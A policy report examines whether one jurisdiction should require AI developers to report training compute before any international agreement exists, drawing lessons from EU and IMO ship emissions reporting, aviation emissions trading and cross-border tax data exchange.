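# Introducing compute reporting for AI training in one jurisdiction before an international agreement

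## What compute reporting is and why it might come before an agreement

Compute reporting is a legal duty on companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) to tell a public authority how much computation they used, or expect to use, to train a model. A single state or a bloc such as the European Union (EU) can introduce it without waiting for others. Governments want the figures partly for their own oversight. If states ever agree on rules for AI training, they will also need figures they can compare with each other's, and no international body appears to collect any. The closest equivalent, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, is a plan for a public repository of AI risk assessments under a voluntary declaration of late 2026. Developers mostly keep their compute figures secret, so negotiators starting today would have to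 rely on guesses.

### What the figure measures

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them by exposing the model to data. A training run is one such process, continuous or in stages, that produces a model or changes its parameters. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, which is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a basic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total FLOP a developer uses to train a model, under a stated rule about which stages count.

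It is easy to confuse FLOP with FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, which is the speed of a chip. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the compute spent on a task to the distance a car has travelled; on that analogy FLOP/s is the reading on the speedometer. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, work through an example with the A100, an Nvidia chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. Run for a week, it performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP. At that rate a single chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP and ten thousand years to reach 10^26. Developers get there in months because they network thousands of chips closely enough to work on one task, an arrangement known as a cluster. (The sum assumes that the chip always runs at its rated speed. Real training runs fall well short of that, so they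 need more chips or more time.)

Those two totals come up often because lawmakers have used them as thresholds, meaning levels above which a duty applies. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25, and a 2023 US executive order that President Trump later revoked used 10^26. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation costs about $7 million at the lower threshold and $70 million at the higher one. Their estimate assumes a rental price they call optimistic, and it leaves out staff costs and everything beyond pre-training, the large first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities.

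### Four duties that use the same number

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 3×10^25 FLOP. Under a plain reporting duty, it must send that figure to the authority but can still train on schedule.

A law can also use the figure to decide whom it covers. It might require anyone who trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP to test it for dangerous capabilities and report serious incidents. The authority may then learn only that a developer has exceeded the threshold. That is enough to enforce the law at home, but it is not much use to a foreign government that wants to know whether the run used three times the threshold or thirty.

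Licensing is much more burdensome than reporting, because the developer must get permission before the run begins. Under a limit, permission may not be available at all. With a cap at 10^25 FLOP, for example, a developer cannot do a larger run, however careful it is. Much of the public debate in late 2026 was about limits of one kind or another. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), for instance, describes a proposal by OpenAI's leaders for flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

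Laws often combine these duties, which is one reason people treat them as one. But there is a good argument for keeping them separate. Heim and Koessler hold that a crude measure of risk should trigger only light, provisional requirements, and that burdensome or final ones need a better measure. If they are right, training compute is a fairly good basis for a reporting duty but a rather poor one for a limit.

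### Why regulators chose compute, and where it fails

Much of the appeal of compute reporting is practical. A developer can calculate training compute from the model's design and the amount of data before the run starts, and large runs cost so much that companies already do this to set their budgets. Heim and Koessler add that firms renting out chips can check the usage without seeing the model or its data. Because cost rises with compute, a high threshold exempts universities and small companies, which can't afford runs that large.

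The figure also gives some indication of what a model can do. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, which is the error in its predictions. Lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. But capabilities can appear abruptly, and risk also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler accept that three imperfect correlations in a row make compute a very crude proxy for risk.

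Training compute also becomes a cruder measure of capability over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that pace, 10^25 FLOP would achieve after three years what required 1.6×10^26 at the start. Further training after pre-training adds to the problem. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, although in 2024 fine-tuning usually took only about one per cent as much computation as pre-training.

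In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them far less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the statement in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, along with Anthropic's recommendation that regulators lower their threshold to 10^25. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum commenter backslashN (2026) called this very bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring large clusters, since dangerous training might soon fit into unmonitored ones. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have exceeded 10^26 FLOP, because McCandlish said only "most".

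The episode, though, offers evidence both for and against compute reporting. A rule that covered only runs above 10^26 FLOP would have missed important models. But McCandlish also said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute, and they learned this only because the company chose to tell them. The company gave an unverified upper bound for most of its models, whereas a reporting duty would require a figure for each.

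### The case for starting with reports

There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. The EU's law counts pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data together, while Heim and Koessler would count pre-training alone. They consider the finer details of method unimportant because training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so a 40 per cent discrepancy amounts to about three months of growth. That seems fair when the figure is used only to decide which models deserve a closer look. It is less reassuring between rival states that suspect each other of undercounting. A domestic reporting requirement brings such disputes out early, while mistakes do little harm.

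Reporting before an agreement also trains officials. People who have processed several rounds of reports know which questions companies misread and which numbers look wrong, and a ministry cannot learn this in the week after a treaty is signed. Early reports provide a more believable baseline too, because once states are bargaining over a limit, they have a reason to distort their figures, for example by overstating past compute to win a larger allowance.

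Reporting requirements seem to face less political resistance than licensing. In July 2026 the newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #176 Part 2*, quoted the White House's departing AI adviser as saying that a formal licensing regime would never happen under President Trump. The same month two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to thezvi's reading in *AI #179 Part 2*, the act would place several reporting duties on developers and reserve full licensing for companies with very large revenue and AI spending. This is modest evidence, because the act is only a bill and its reports concern risks and incidents more than compute.

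Research on climate policy uses the term "policy sequencing" for the idea that a mild first measure can prepare the way for a stronger one. In *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017) start from the barriers that stop governments from adopting strict policies at once: cost, opposition from groups that stand to lose, weak institutions, and free riding by other jurisdictions. In a "ratcheting-up" sequence, an early policy weakens a barrier and so makes a stricter policy possible later. In a "ratcheting-out" sequence, the early policy opens the way to wider coverage, including more jurisdictions. A jurisdiction that moved first on compute reporting would hope for this second pattern.

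Their German case shows how the institutional part can work. The environment ministry began in 1986, after the Chernobyl accident, with responsibility for nuclear safety and little experience of energy policy. It took charge of a renewable electricity law in 1991 and drew on that experience when it designed the law's successor in 2000. When it later took the lead in implementing the EU's carbon market, it had to develop expertise and emissions data as it went, because no other multinational greenhouse gas market existed. An office for compute reports would also start with little expertise or data.

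Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, studied the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters and found that sequences leading towards carbon pricing recur consistently. This does not show that the early policies caused the later ones. To show causation, one would have to establish that a barrier existed, how the earlier policy lowered it, and that the stricter policy followed as a result, which Pahle and colleagues concede is very hard.

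A bigger problem for the analogy is that most of these sequences depended on financial support. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, attribute the success of California and the EU to early policies that built up industries with an interest in decarbonisation and made clean technology cheaper. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* likewise recommends starting with support for investment, because it produces political change as well as innovation. A reporting duty provides no subsidy, and although it might create some work for auditors, it is unlikely to create a lobby comparable to the German solar industry. The narrower claim about institutions still applies. So does a point that Pahle and colleagues take from the political scientist Paul Pierson's work, that governments escape from bad policies mainly by learning, which requires monitoring. The EU's 2015 rules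 on reporting ships' emissions, which preceded a global system by a year, are a closer precedent than any subsidy.

### Objections to going first

Companies might move their training to a country that doesn't require reporting. Climate economists call this leakage, and Pahle and colleagues treat it as a main reason why acting alone is expensive. Reporting seems to give companies little incentive to move, since filing a figure costs almost nothing compared with a training run worth tens of millions of dollars. A jurisdiction can also require reporting from anyone who sells a model in its market, wherever the chips are. Developers would have more reason to move if they saw reporting as the first step towards a cap they wanted to escape. Rules can instead spread to other jurisdictions, which Pahle and colleagues call "reverse leakage". California's vehicle emission standards spread to other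 American states and repeatedly led to stricter federal standards. But California had a special power under federal law to set stricter standards, and nothing like it exists between countries.

Developers' more immediate complaint is that the figures would help their competitors. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's numbers had a competitive downside. A rival that knows both what a model can do and how much compute went into it can tell how efficient its developer is. Confidential filing mostly solves this problem, because developers report to an authority and not to the public. But outsiders cannot check a secret register, and the problem returns if governments later want to exchange the figures, since some governments are backing rival companies.

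The best-supported objection is that an early law may entrench a poor measure. Pahle and colleagues call the general danger "bad lock-in". In one of their examples, exemptions for older sources of pollution proved hard to withdraw. In another, German renewable energy companies that had grown through early policy support became, on anecdotal evidence, opponents of stricter carbon pricing that would replace that support. A compute threshold could gain defenders in the same way, especially among companies just below it.

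OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed a common speed limit for the industry based on pre-training loss. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, responded with figures reproduced in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but scored well below it on an index of capabilities (137 against 149), so the limit would have applied to the weaker model first. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure. His evidence does not concern compute, but the worry applies to any single number with heavy consequences.

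Companies have less reason to game a report that has few consequences, and a reporting law can require more than one figure. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) in effect proposes a regular compute allocation report, in which a company states, perhaps every two weeks, how it divides its computing power between serving customers, research and other uses, and an outside auditor verifies the statement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already offers a voluntary snapshot of this kind. Dean and Larsen list ways around the scheme, such as using computing power outside the company or labelling work on capabilities as something else, so a second figure would make a change harder to hide but not impossible. The law should also give its regulator the power to revise the measure, and it should include an alignment clause,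 a commitment to review the rules if an international system is agreed.

Finally, a government may pass a reporting law so that it can say it has acted. *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, a study of the United States, found that starting with subsidies did not remove the need for penalties of similar size later. According to the press summary, Scimex's *'Carrots' can't save the climate*, the eventual carbon price had to be at least as high as under penalties alone. By analogy, years of compute reports would better inform the decision about limits but would not make it easier. The risk that a reporting law displaces stricter rules is greater in a jurisdiction that has the votes to pass them. In Washington in 2026, a general licensing regime apparently was not an option, so a reporting law there would hardly have displaced one.

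## How European ship reporting led to a global data system

In April 2015, the EU adopted rules for monitoring, reporting and verifying ships' carbon dioxide emissions (EU MRV). Eighteen months later, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates international shipping, adopted a worldwide data collection system for ships' fuel use (IMO DCS). The evidence better supports the claim that the European law sped up talks that had already begun than the stronger claim that it produced the global system.

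### From proposal to first reports

The IMO started work on greenhouse gases in 1997. In 2011 it adopted an efficiency index for new ships and required ships to carry an energy efficiency plan, but the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2019) called its progress relatively slow. In 2013 the Commission, the EU's executive, published its own strategy, under which large ships using European ports would first report their emissions. Reduction targets would follow, and further measures, possibly including a carbon price, would come later. The Commission proposed a regulation for the reporting step, also in 2013.

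Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a deal on 18 November 2014, according to European Sources Online's *Agreement on monitoring of CO2 emissions from ships* (2014). Some countries with large shipping industries objected. Greece and Malta told the Council in a statement that they doubted the text would help the IMO develop international rules. They and Cyprus voted against it in March 2015, and Poland abstained, according to Agence Europe's *Council finalises position on monitoring ships' CO2 emissions* (2015). The text still passed because it needed only a qualified majority.

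The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2015/757* (2015), dates from 29 April 2015. Companies had until 31 August 2017 to prepare monitoring plans. They began collecting data on 1 January 2018 and had to submit their first reports by 30 April 2019.

The IMO's member states agreed on their own system in April 2016 and adopted it on 28 October. It entered into force on 1 March 2018. Data collection began on 1 January 2019, exactly a year after the EU's, and the first reports were due at the end of March 2020.

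### What a ship operator does

Both systems originally applied to ships above 5,000 gross tonnes (a measure of a ship's volume). Under the EU rules, a company that runs a bulk carrier, a ship for loose cargo such as grain or ore, first fills in a mandatory template for a monitoring plan, which explains how it will measure the ship's fuel use. An independent verifier, accredited by a national body, then assesses the plan.

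The company can work out how much fuel a ship uses from the delivery notes that come with each load, from tank readings or from flow meters. It then multiplies the tonnes of each fuel by an emission factor, the amount of CO2 that a tonne of that fuel produces. It may instead measure the CO2 in the exhaust, a method that *EU MRV Data-Based Review of the Ship Energy Efficiency Framework* (2025) treats as more precise.

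For each voyage to, from or between ports in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), the company records fuel, emissions, distance, time at sea and the cargo on board. At the end of the year it adds up these figures, with separate totals for arrivals, departures, trips between European ports and time in port. The verifier checks the annual report, and the company then files it in a database run by the European Maritime Safety Agency, where the Commission can read it. The verifier also issues a document of compliance, which the ship must carry from 30 June. By the same date the Commission publishes annual figures for every ship by name.

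The IMO's system requires less detail. The company adds a data collection plan to the energy efficiency plan that the ship already carries, and the IMO's template for it is optional. The IMO's guidelines list delivery notes, flow meters and tank readings as ways to measure fuel use. According to the law firm CMS, the original rules required the ship's technical characteristics and yearly totals for distance travelled, hours under way and each type of fuel used. The company does not have to estimate CO2 emissions, though anyone can do so from the fuel totals.

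The company sends these totals to the flag state (the country where it registered the ship) or to an organisation that state has authorised. The recipient verifies them under national rules and issues a statement of compliance. The flag state passes the data to the IMO, whose staff summarise them for member governments.

The choice of who receives the reports affects which ships the EU can monitor. Under the IMO system, a Panama-flagged ship sailing between two European ports reports to Panama. The Commission estimated that ships flagged outside the area made about a third of the calls at its ports but caused about half of the related emissions. If the EU had relied on flag states alone, it would not have received those ships' reports. The two systems also differ in coverage. The EU leaves out fishing vessels and dredgers, which the IMO includes, while the IMO leaves out domestic voyages.

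The two systems also differ in how much data they make public. The Commission expected publication to reduce fuel use by about 2 per cent, because customers could compare ships and owners would notice cheap improvements. The IMO designed its database to hide each ship's identity, even from member governments. In April 2025 its environment committee approved draft amendments that would let governments see identifiable data and give the public an anonymised version. The law firm Thommessen's *IMO Data Collection System on Fuel Consumption* (2026) still listed the amendments as awaiting adoption in March 2026.

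Reporting turned out to be cheap. In 2013 the Commission estimated that monitoring and reporting would cost €26.1 million a year for about 11,400 ships, or roughly €2,300 per ship. That was 0.28 per cent of average operating costs, excluding fuel. The Commission had expected verification to cost another €4,500 per ship, but industry sources later gave figures below €1,000.

The 2025 review examined the published European figures for 12,802 ships in 2023 and found significant errors and omissions, even though verifiers had checked the reports. Some ships had reported different kinds of design-efficiency index in different years. The spreadsheet for 2023 was already in its 45th edition. But outsiders could find these faults, which would be much harder in an anonymous database.

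### One ship through both formulas

The most contested difference concerned cargo. The EU asks how much cargo a ship actually carried. The IMO's original system instead used deadweight, the weight that a ship can carry, as a stand-in. The Commission's comparison of the two systems gives two versions of "transport work", the amount of carrying that a ship does. Dividing emissions by each version gives two efficiency figures:

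EU figure = CO2 emitted ÷ (cargo carried × distance)

Deadweight figure = CO2 emitted ÷ (deadweight × distance)

Suppose a bulk carrier has a deadweight of 80,000 tonnes and sails 50,000 nautical miles in a year. It carries 75,000 tonnes of ore on every outward trip and returns empty, so it has cargo for half the distance. It burns 5,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, and at 3.114 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of fuel it emits 15,570 tonnes.

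Now suppose that a sister ship finds return cargoes and sails loaded for 45,000 of its 50,000 miles. It burns somewhat more fuel because it is heavier. (The ships are invented, and the calculation treats the load as constant whenever there is cargo on board.)

| | Returns empty | Finds return cargoes |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel burned | 5,000 tonnes | 5,500 tonnes |
| CO2 emitted | 15,570 tonnes | 17,127 tonnes |
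| Cargo × distance | 1.875 billion tonne-miles | 3.375 billion tonne-miles |
| Deadweight × distance | 4 billion tonne-miles | 4 billion tonne-miles |
| EU figure | 8.3 g per tonne-mile | 5.1 g per tonne-mile |
| Deadweight figure | 3.9 g per tonne-mile | 4.3 g per tonne-mile |

The sister ship does 80 per cent more carrying for 10 per cent more fuel, so the EU figure shows it as much more efficient. The deadweight figure ranks it as the less efficient ship. That figure also makes both ships look cleaner than they are, because it counts cargo they didn't carry.

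Environmental groups made this objection when the Commission considered switching to deadweight. But there were also reasonable arguments for the switch. Shipowners regarded cargo data as commercially sensitive, and deadweight is simpler to report. Figures based on deadweight also vary less from ship to ship, so regulators can more easily set a baseline and follow a trend. I don't think this advantage is decisive, because part of the variation that deadweight removes is the difference between full and empty ships.

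The IMO has since moved towards the European measure. Amendments in force since August 2025 require companies to report actual transport work. According to Thommessen, this applies to existing ships starting with their 2026 data.

### Whether Europe caused the global system

The Commission gives the EU most of the credit. In its 2019 assessment, it says the IMO opened negotiations on a data system after the EU had adopted its regulation, and was "inspired by it". But the talks must have started earlier. In November 2014, five months before the adoption, the International Chamber of Shipping (ICS), the global association of shipowners, complained that the EU was about to pre-empt IMO negotiations that were already making good progress, according to MarineLink's *EU Regulation on CO2 Reporting a Setback for ICS Efforts* (2014). The EU's governments also knew about the talks, and presented their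 deal as a contribution to them in the Council of the EU's *Monitoring of CO2 emissions from ships* (2014).

The ICS warned that a regional law would complicate and perhaps jeopardise the talks, because China, India and other developing countries were already wary of new carbon rules. But 17 months later, in April 2016, the IMO's members unanimously agreed on mandatory reporting.

By then the ICS was giving a different account. Its chairman, Esben Poulsson, said that many governments outside the EU initially had reservations about the IMO system. He claimed that these were "only overcome" when the industry argued that the alternative was a regional regime imposed by the EU (Maritime Professional, *ICS Starts Major Campaign on MRV*, 2016).

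This is the best evidence that the European law mattered. Poulsson's association had opposed the law and had done the persuading itself, so it was in a position to know. But it also had a motive to exaggerate, because it wanted the EU to "live up to its side of the bargain" and adopt the IMO's rules, and that demand would seem fairer if the European threat had secured the agreement. Poulsson did not name any of the reluctant governments.

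The threat was at least credible, because the EU could demand reports from any ship that used its ports, whatever its flag. A government could not spare its shipowners from reporting by blocking the IMO system. Such governments could also expect to prefer the IMO system, since their own administrations would receive the reports and nobody would publish the names of ships.

The Paris Agreement is a rival explanation for the IMO's decision. Governments concluded it in December 2015, four months before the IMO deal, and the ICS responded immediately by proposing that the IMO set a carbon contribution for shipping. The Commission's assessment says the IMO acted after the agreement entered into force, but the agreement did so only on 4 November 2016, a week after the IMO's formal decision. Any influence must therefore have come from the negotiations and the political mood around them. That mood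 and the European threat both pressed the IMO to act in the same months, so the timing alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

The IMO's own mandatory efficiency rules had also been in force since 2013, and a data system was a natural next step. The IMO would probably have created one eventually without the EU, though perhaps later or in a weaker form. The European law had less influence on the system's design. Both systems used the 5,000-tonne threshold and annual reports, but the IMO did not adopt the EU's use of independent verifiers, its publication of data for each ship or, in the first years, its collection of cargo figures.

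### The alignment clause

The EU had prepared for a global system with an alignment clause in Article 22 of its regulation. If there was an international agreement on reporting or reducing ships' emissions, the Commission would have to review the regulation and, "if appropriate", propose amendments. The Parliament and the Council would have to approve any change.

Shipowners had wanted the Commission to align its rules fully with the IMO's. The ICS already doubted in 2014 that the Commission would do so, and in 2016 it began a campaign to press for full alignment and planned to enlist the United States and China. Poulsson warned that other governments would see a refusal to realign as bad faith and might hesitate over further carbon measures. In the Commission's consultation, some shipping companies argued that the IMO system should replace the European one.

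The Commission considered leaving its rules alone, aligning some of them with the IMO's, or aligning nearly all the technical ones. In February 2019 it proposed the second option. The EU would adopt the IMO's definitions of a company, a reporting period, distance and hours under way, and would bring its monitoring plans closer to the IMO's. Reporting deadweight would become compulsory and reporting cargo optional. The Commission accepted that this would lose some information about efficiency but thought the reduction in paperwork justified it.

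It refused to give up independent verification, publication of each ship's data, or the coverage of domestic voyages and ports. It also refused to let flag states become the sole recipients of the data. Its reasons were consistent with the law's purpose. Annual totals from each flag state cannot show how much a ship emitted on voyages to Europe, and customers cannot use anonymous data to choose an efficient ship. Abolishing publication would not have reduced companies' paperwork either.

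EU governments also favoured partial alignment in the negotiating position they adopted in October 2019, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts its position on revision of MRV regulation*. Yet the EU still requires figures for actual cargo, and in March 2026 Thommessen described partial alignment as something the EU was still considering. The IMO has meanwhile moved towards using actual transport work, which has removed much of the reason for the EU to switch to deadweight.

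Instead, the number of systems has grown. After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom introduced a regime that largely mirrors the European one, as Thommessen's *EU MRV Regulation* (2026) explains. A ship that trades between Asia, Rotterdam and Southampton may now have to satisfy three sets of rules. The alignment clause guaranteed a review but could not force the EU to accept a system that did less than its own.

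### From reports to charges

In 2014 the ICS suspected that governments wanted cargo data to build a compulsory efficiency index, which they could then use to impose financial penalties. It was right to expect that reporting would lead to further regulation. In 2021 the IMO adopted a Carbon Intensity Indicator, which uses the data collection system to rate ships on their yearly operations. It has been in force since January 2023. The usual version for cargo ships divides emissions by deadweight and distance, so it has the same weakness as the worked example. The 2025 review cites a study of four vessels in which the ratings depended heavily on how much time the ships spent idle or loaded, and another study which showed that complying with the indicator can increase some ships' emissions.

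Since 2024, the EU has also charged for the reported emissions. Its Emissions Trading System requires shipping companies to surrender allowances for emissions on European voyages, and the verified reports determine how many they owe. The system counts all emissions between two EU ports and half of those between an EU port and a foreign one. The price was €66.83 per tonne in April 2025, according to *EU, IMO alignment of bunker emission rules in focus* (Lin and Washington, 2025). If the bulk carrier that returned empty sailed only between EU and foreign ports, and the charge applied in full, it would owe about €520,000 a year, based on a report that cost a few thousand euros to prepare.

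The reporting duty and its uses have both expanded. The duty now covers methane and nitrous oxide as well as CO2, and since 2025 it has applied to general cargo ships and offshore vessels of 400 gross tonnes or more. A separate European law, FuelEU Maritime, has required cleaner fuel since January 2025, and companies report under it through the same database.

The Commission had announced this sequence in 2013, so shipowners had warning. The EU took six years to go from the first monitoring to the first charges, and the global process has been much slower.

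In 2018 the IMO set a target of cutting emissions by at least half by 2050, and in 2023 it replaced this with net zero by or around 2050. In April 2025 its members voted 63 to 16 for a draft Net-Zero Framework, which combined a fuel standard with a carbon price. The framework would set two limits on the greenhouse gases a ship's fuel produces per unit of energy, and both would tighten each year from 2028. Ships that exceeded a limit would pay $100 or $380 per tonne, depending on which one. The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries.

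That vote approved the draft but did not adopt it. In October 2025, after the United States threatened supporters with sanctions and visa restrictions, governments accepted a Saudi motion to postpone adoption for a year, according to *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV.

They met again in London from 30 November to 4 December 2026 but did not hold the vote. The World Resources Institute, in *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), attributed the failure to a handful of countries and said that most had supported the core design. An observer for a German conservation group, quoted in cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt*, counted the United States, Saudi Arabia, Argentina, Panama and Liberia among the opponents. Panama and Liberia are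 important flag states. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote because he thought a divided membership would find it harder to agree on guidelines and verification afterwards (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026).

The members approved an outline for a new text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the outline's single limit, which would split into two at an unspecified date, with the levels still to be negotiated. Companies that missed the limit could invest in projects to decarbonise shipping, and perhaps earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. A delegate told Carbon Brief that nobody really knew how this option would work.

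Talks on the new text resume in April 2027, with another important meeting in October, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price*. Dominguez explained in Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026) that substantial changes must circulate for six months before adoption. The rules would take effect 16 months after adoption, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). If governments approved a text in April and adopted it in October, it could enter into force in early 2029. Under the outline, the first compliance period starts in January 2030. By then the IMO would have been collecting fuel data for 11 years.

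Better data could not settle this dispute, because the governments disagreed about who should pay and whether there should be a compulsory price at all. In 2016 they had unanimously agreed to much less. They required a report that most shipowners could compile from records already on board, and they left the question of charges open.

The problem of aligning European and global rules has also returned, with more money at stake. Lin and Washington report that the EU will adjust its charges only if the global rules are at least as ambitious. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that in 2030 a ship trading within the EU would pay more than $710 per tonne of a common marine fuel under European rules, against $160 under the IMO framework as approved in April 2025. The outline of December 2026 is even weaker, so European shipowners will probably face both sets of charges if the IMO ever adopts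 its own.

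## Other cases of national reporting that spread, and some that met resistance

As with shipping, international systems have followed national or regional rules on airlines' emissions, foreign bank accounts, the identity of financial firms and industrial pollution. In two of these cases, the United States acted first but did not join the international system that followed.

### Airlines: two years of reports before any charge

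In 2008 the EU decided to bring aviation into its Emissions Trading System, the carbon market it later extended to ships. The original plan covered flights within Europe and international flights into and out of it, and required airlines to surrender an allowance for every tonne of CO2. The EU's airports gave it the same leverage over airlines that it had over ships.

The charge applied to emissions from 1 January 2012, but airlines also had to report their emissions for 2010 and 2011. They owed nothing for those years, so their behaviour gives some idea of how they regarded reporting on its own. For 2011 they filed more than 1,200 reports. According to a Commission statement reprinted in TravelDailyNews' *Emissions trading annual compliance round-up shows declining emissions in 2011* (2012), ten commercial airlines, all from China and India, had systematically failed to report. They accounted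 for less than 1 per cent of the reports and less than 3 per cent of the emissions.

Far more governments than that had objected to the scheme. According to the Aviation Environment Federation's *Over 99% of operators are complying with EU ETS requirements* (2012), airlines from 24 other countries in a "Coalition of the Unwilling" filed on time, although their governments had committed to challenging the law. Air Cargo News' *ETS levy boycott ‘thwarted’* (2012) reported that American airlines had gone to court, then dropped the case and asked their government to step in.

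So most of the resistance seems to have been to paying. The evidence is imperfect, because airlines that refused to report risked penalties, and they could report and still fight the charge. The Chinese government had also forbidden its airlines to take part in the scheme at all, and it is unclear whether it would have allowed them to report without a charge.

Foreign pressure led the EU to "stop the clock" for flights to and from countries outside Europe. Brazzola (2026), in *EU Aviation between Crisis and Climate Policy*, attributes the pressure chiefly to China and the United States, which objected to the EU's unilaterally putting a price on their airlines' emissions. Under the 2012 proposal, which EU Monitor reproduces, authorities would take no action against airlines that failed to meet their obligations to report or to surrender allowances for these flights. The EU had put both duties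 in one law and suspended enforcement of both, though almost every airline had complied with the reporting duty. A compute law that tied reporting to a cap in the same way would run the same risk.

Flights within Europe stayed in the system, and authorities treated reporting their emissions as a separate duty from surrendering allowances. The Dutch regulator decided to fine a Chinese airline for failing to report its 2012 emissions, according to Transport & Environment's *Netherlands and Germany fine foreign airlines over ETS*. The airline also faced a penalty of about €590,000, or €100 for each of the almost 5,900 tonnes of CO2 for which it had not surrendered allowances.

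The suspension gave the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, time to agree on a global measure. In 2016 ICAO adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). Airlines in the scheme buy credits from climate projects elsewhere to offset only their emissions above a baseline, rather than needing an allowance for every tonne. ICAO now sets the baseline at 85 per cent of the 2019 level. Brazzola reports that these credits cost roughly $10–22 per tonne, compared with €66–93 for an EU allowance.

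As of January 2026, 130 countries, including the United States, were taking part in the scheme, according to the American Action Forum's *U.S.-EU Aviation Carbon Price Battle Ahead*. But Brazzola puts its coverage at only about 60 per cent of international aviation emissions, because it leaves out flights involving China, India, Brazil and Russia. Participation becomes mandatory for most countries in 2027.

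CORSIA's monitoring rules apply even to states that don't take part in its offsetting. Since 2019, ICAO's standards have called on all its member states to collect yearly CO2 figures from airlines that emit more than 10,000 tonnes on international flights. An airline first submits a monitoring plan. It then calculates its CO2 from the fuel it burns, has an independent verifier check the result and reports to its home state, which passes the figures to ICAO. The IMO's system relies on flag states in much the same way.

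EU law required the Commission to judge by July 2026 whether CORSIA was good enough, a more demanding arrangement than the alignment clause for ships. The Commission decided it was not, and on 17 July it proposed to charge for departing flights of up to 5,000 kilometres from 2029. GreenAir News worked out that this would cover flights from Frankfurt to Istanbul and Dubai but not to the United States, China, India or Brazil. The objections that followed were again to the charge. The US transport department still said it was "deeply concerned", ICAO complained of duplicative measures, and the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, accused the EU of "repeating an historic error".

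### Tax: the United States starts a system and stays outside it

The United States taxes its citizens even when they live abroad, and in 2010 Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) to find the accounts they held in foreign banks. The act required those banks to identify and report their American customers. A bank that refused faced a 30 per cent withholding tax on certain payments from American sources. Few large banks could afford to give up American investments, so the threat worked far beyond US territory.

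Foreign banks objected to the cost, and in some countries privacy law prevented them from giving customers' details to another government. The United States dealt with the legal problem through agreements with those governments. Under the most common type of agreement, a bank reports to its own country's tax authority, which sends the data to the United States. Automatic exchanges under these agreements began in 2015.

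By then other governments were setting up their own system. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, had published the Common Reporting Standard in 2014 at the urging of the G20, the group of the largest economies. The *International Exchange of Information Manual* of HMRC, Britain's tax authority, explains that the OECD drew heavily on how countries had implemented FATCA, to reduce costs for financial institutions. This is better evidence of influence than exists for shipping, because the OECD deliberately reused FATCA's methods. Once banks had paid for systems to find their American customers, it was presumably much cheaper to extend those systems to customers from other countries, such as France and Germany.

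Suppose a German resident has an investment account in Singapore. The broker gives Singapore's tax authority the customer's name, address, date of birth and tax number, the account number, the balance on 31 December and the year's income from the account. Singapore then sends this information to Germany. Most governments exchange data under a single multilateral agreement, so they don't have to negotiate with each partner from scratch, and all of them use the same transmission system. The OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* describes both. The first exchanges were in 2017, and over 100 jurisdictions have implemented the standard.

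Governments had a strong reason to join. The EU Tax Observatory's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (2026) cites an estimate that taxpayers had failed to report more than 90 per cent of offshore financial wealth before the international reforms. A government that joined had to bear the cost of collecting its own reports, but it also learned about its residents' offshore accounts from other members' reports.

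Unlike FATCA, the standard goes by tax residence, not citizenship, and has no withholding tax. The United States never joined. A note to the OECD's *AEOI Commitments*, a list of which jurisdictions have promised to exchange data, records that the country exchanges information under FATCA instead. The United States receives more information than it sends, and the note adds that the American agreements acknowledge the need for it to reach equivalent levels of exchange. IMI Daily's *7 Countries That Won’t Share Your Financial Data*, a guide for people shopping for a second residency, includes the United States among its seven.

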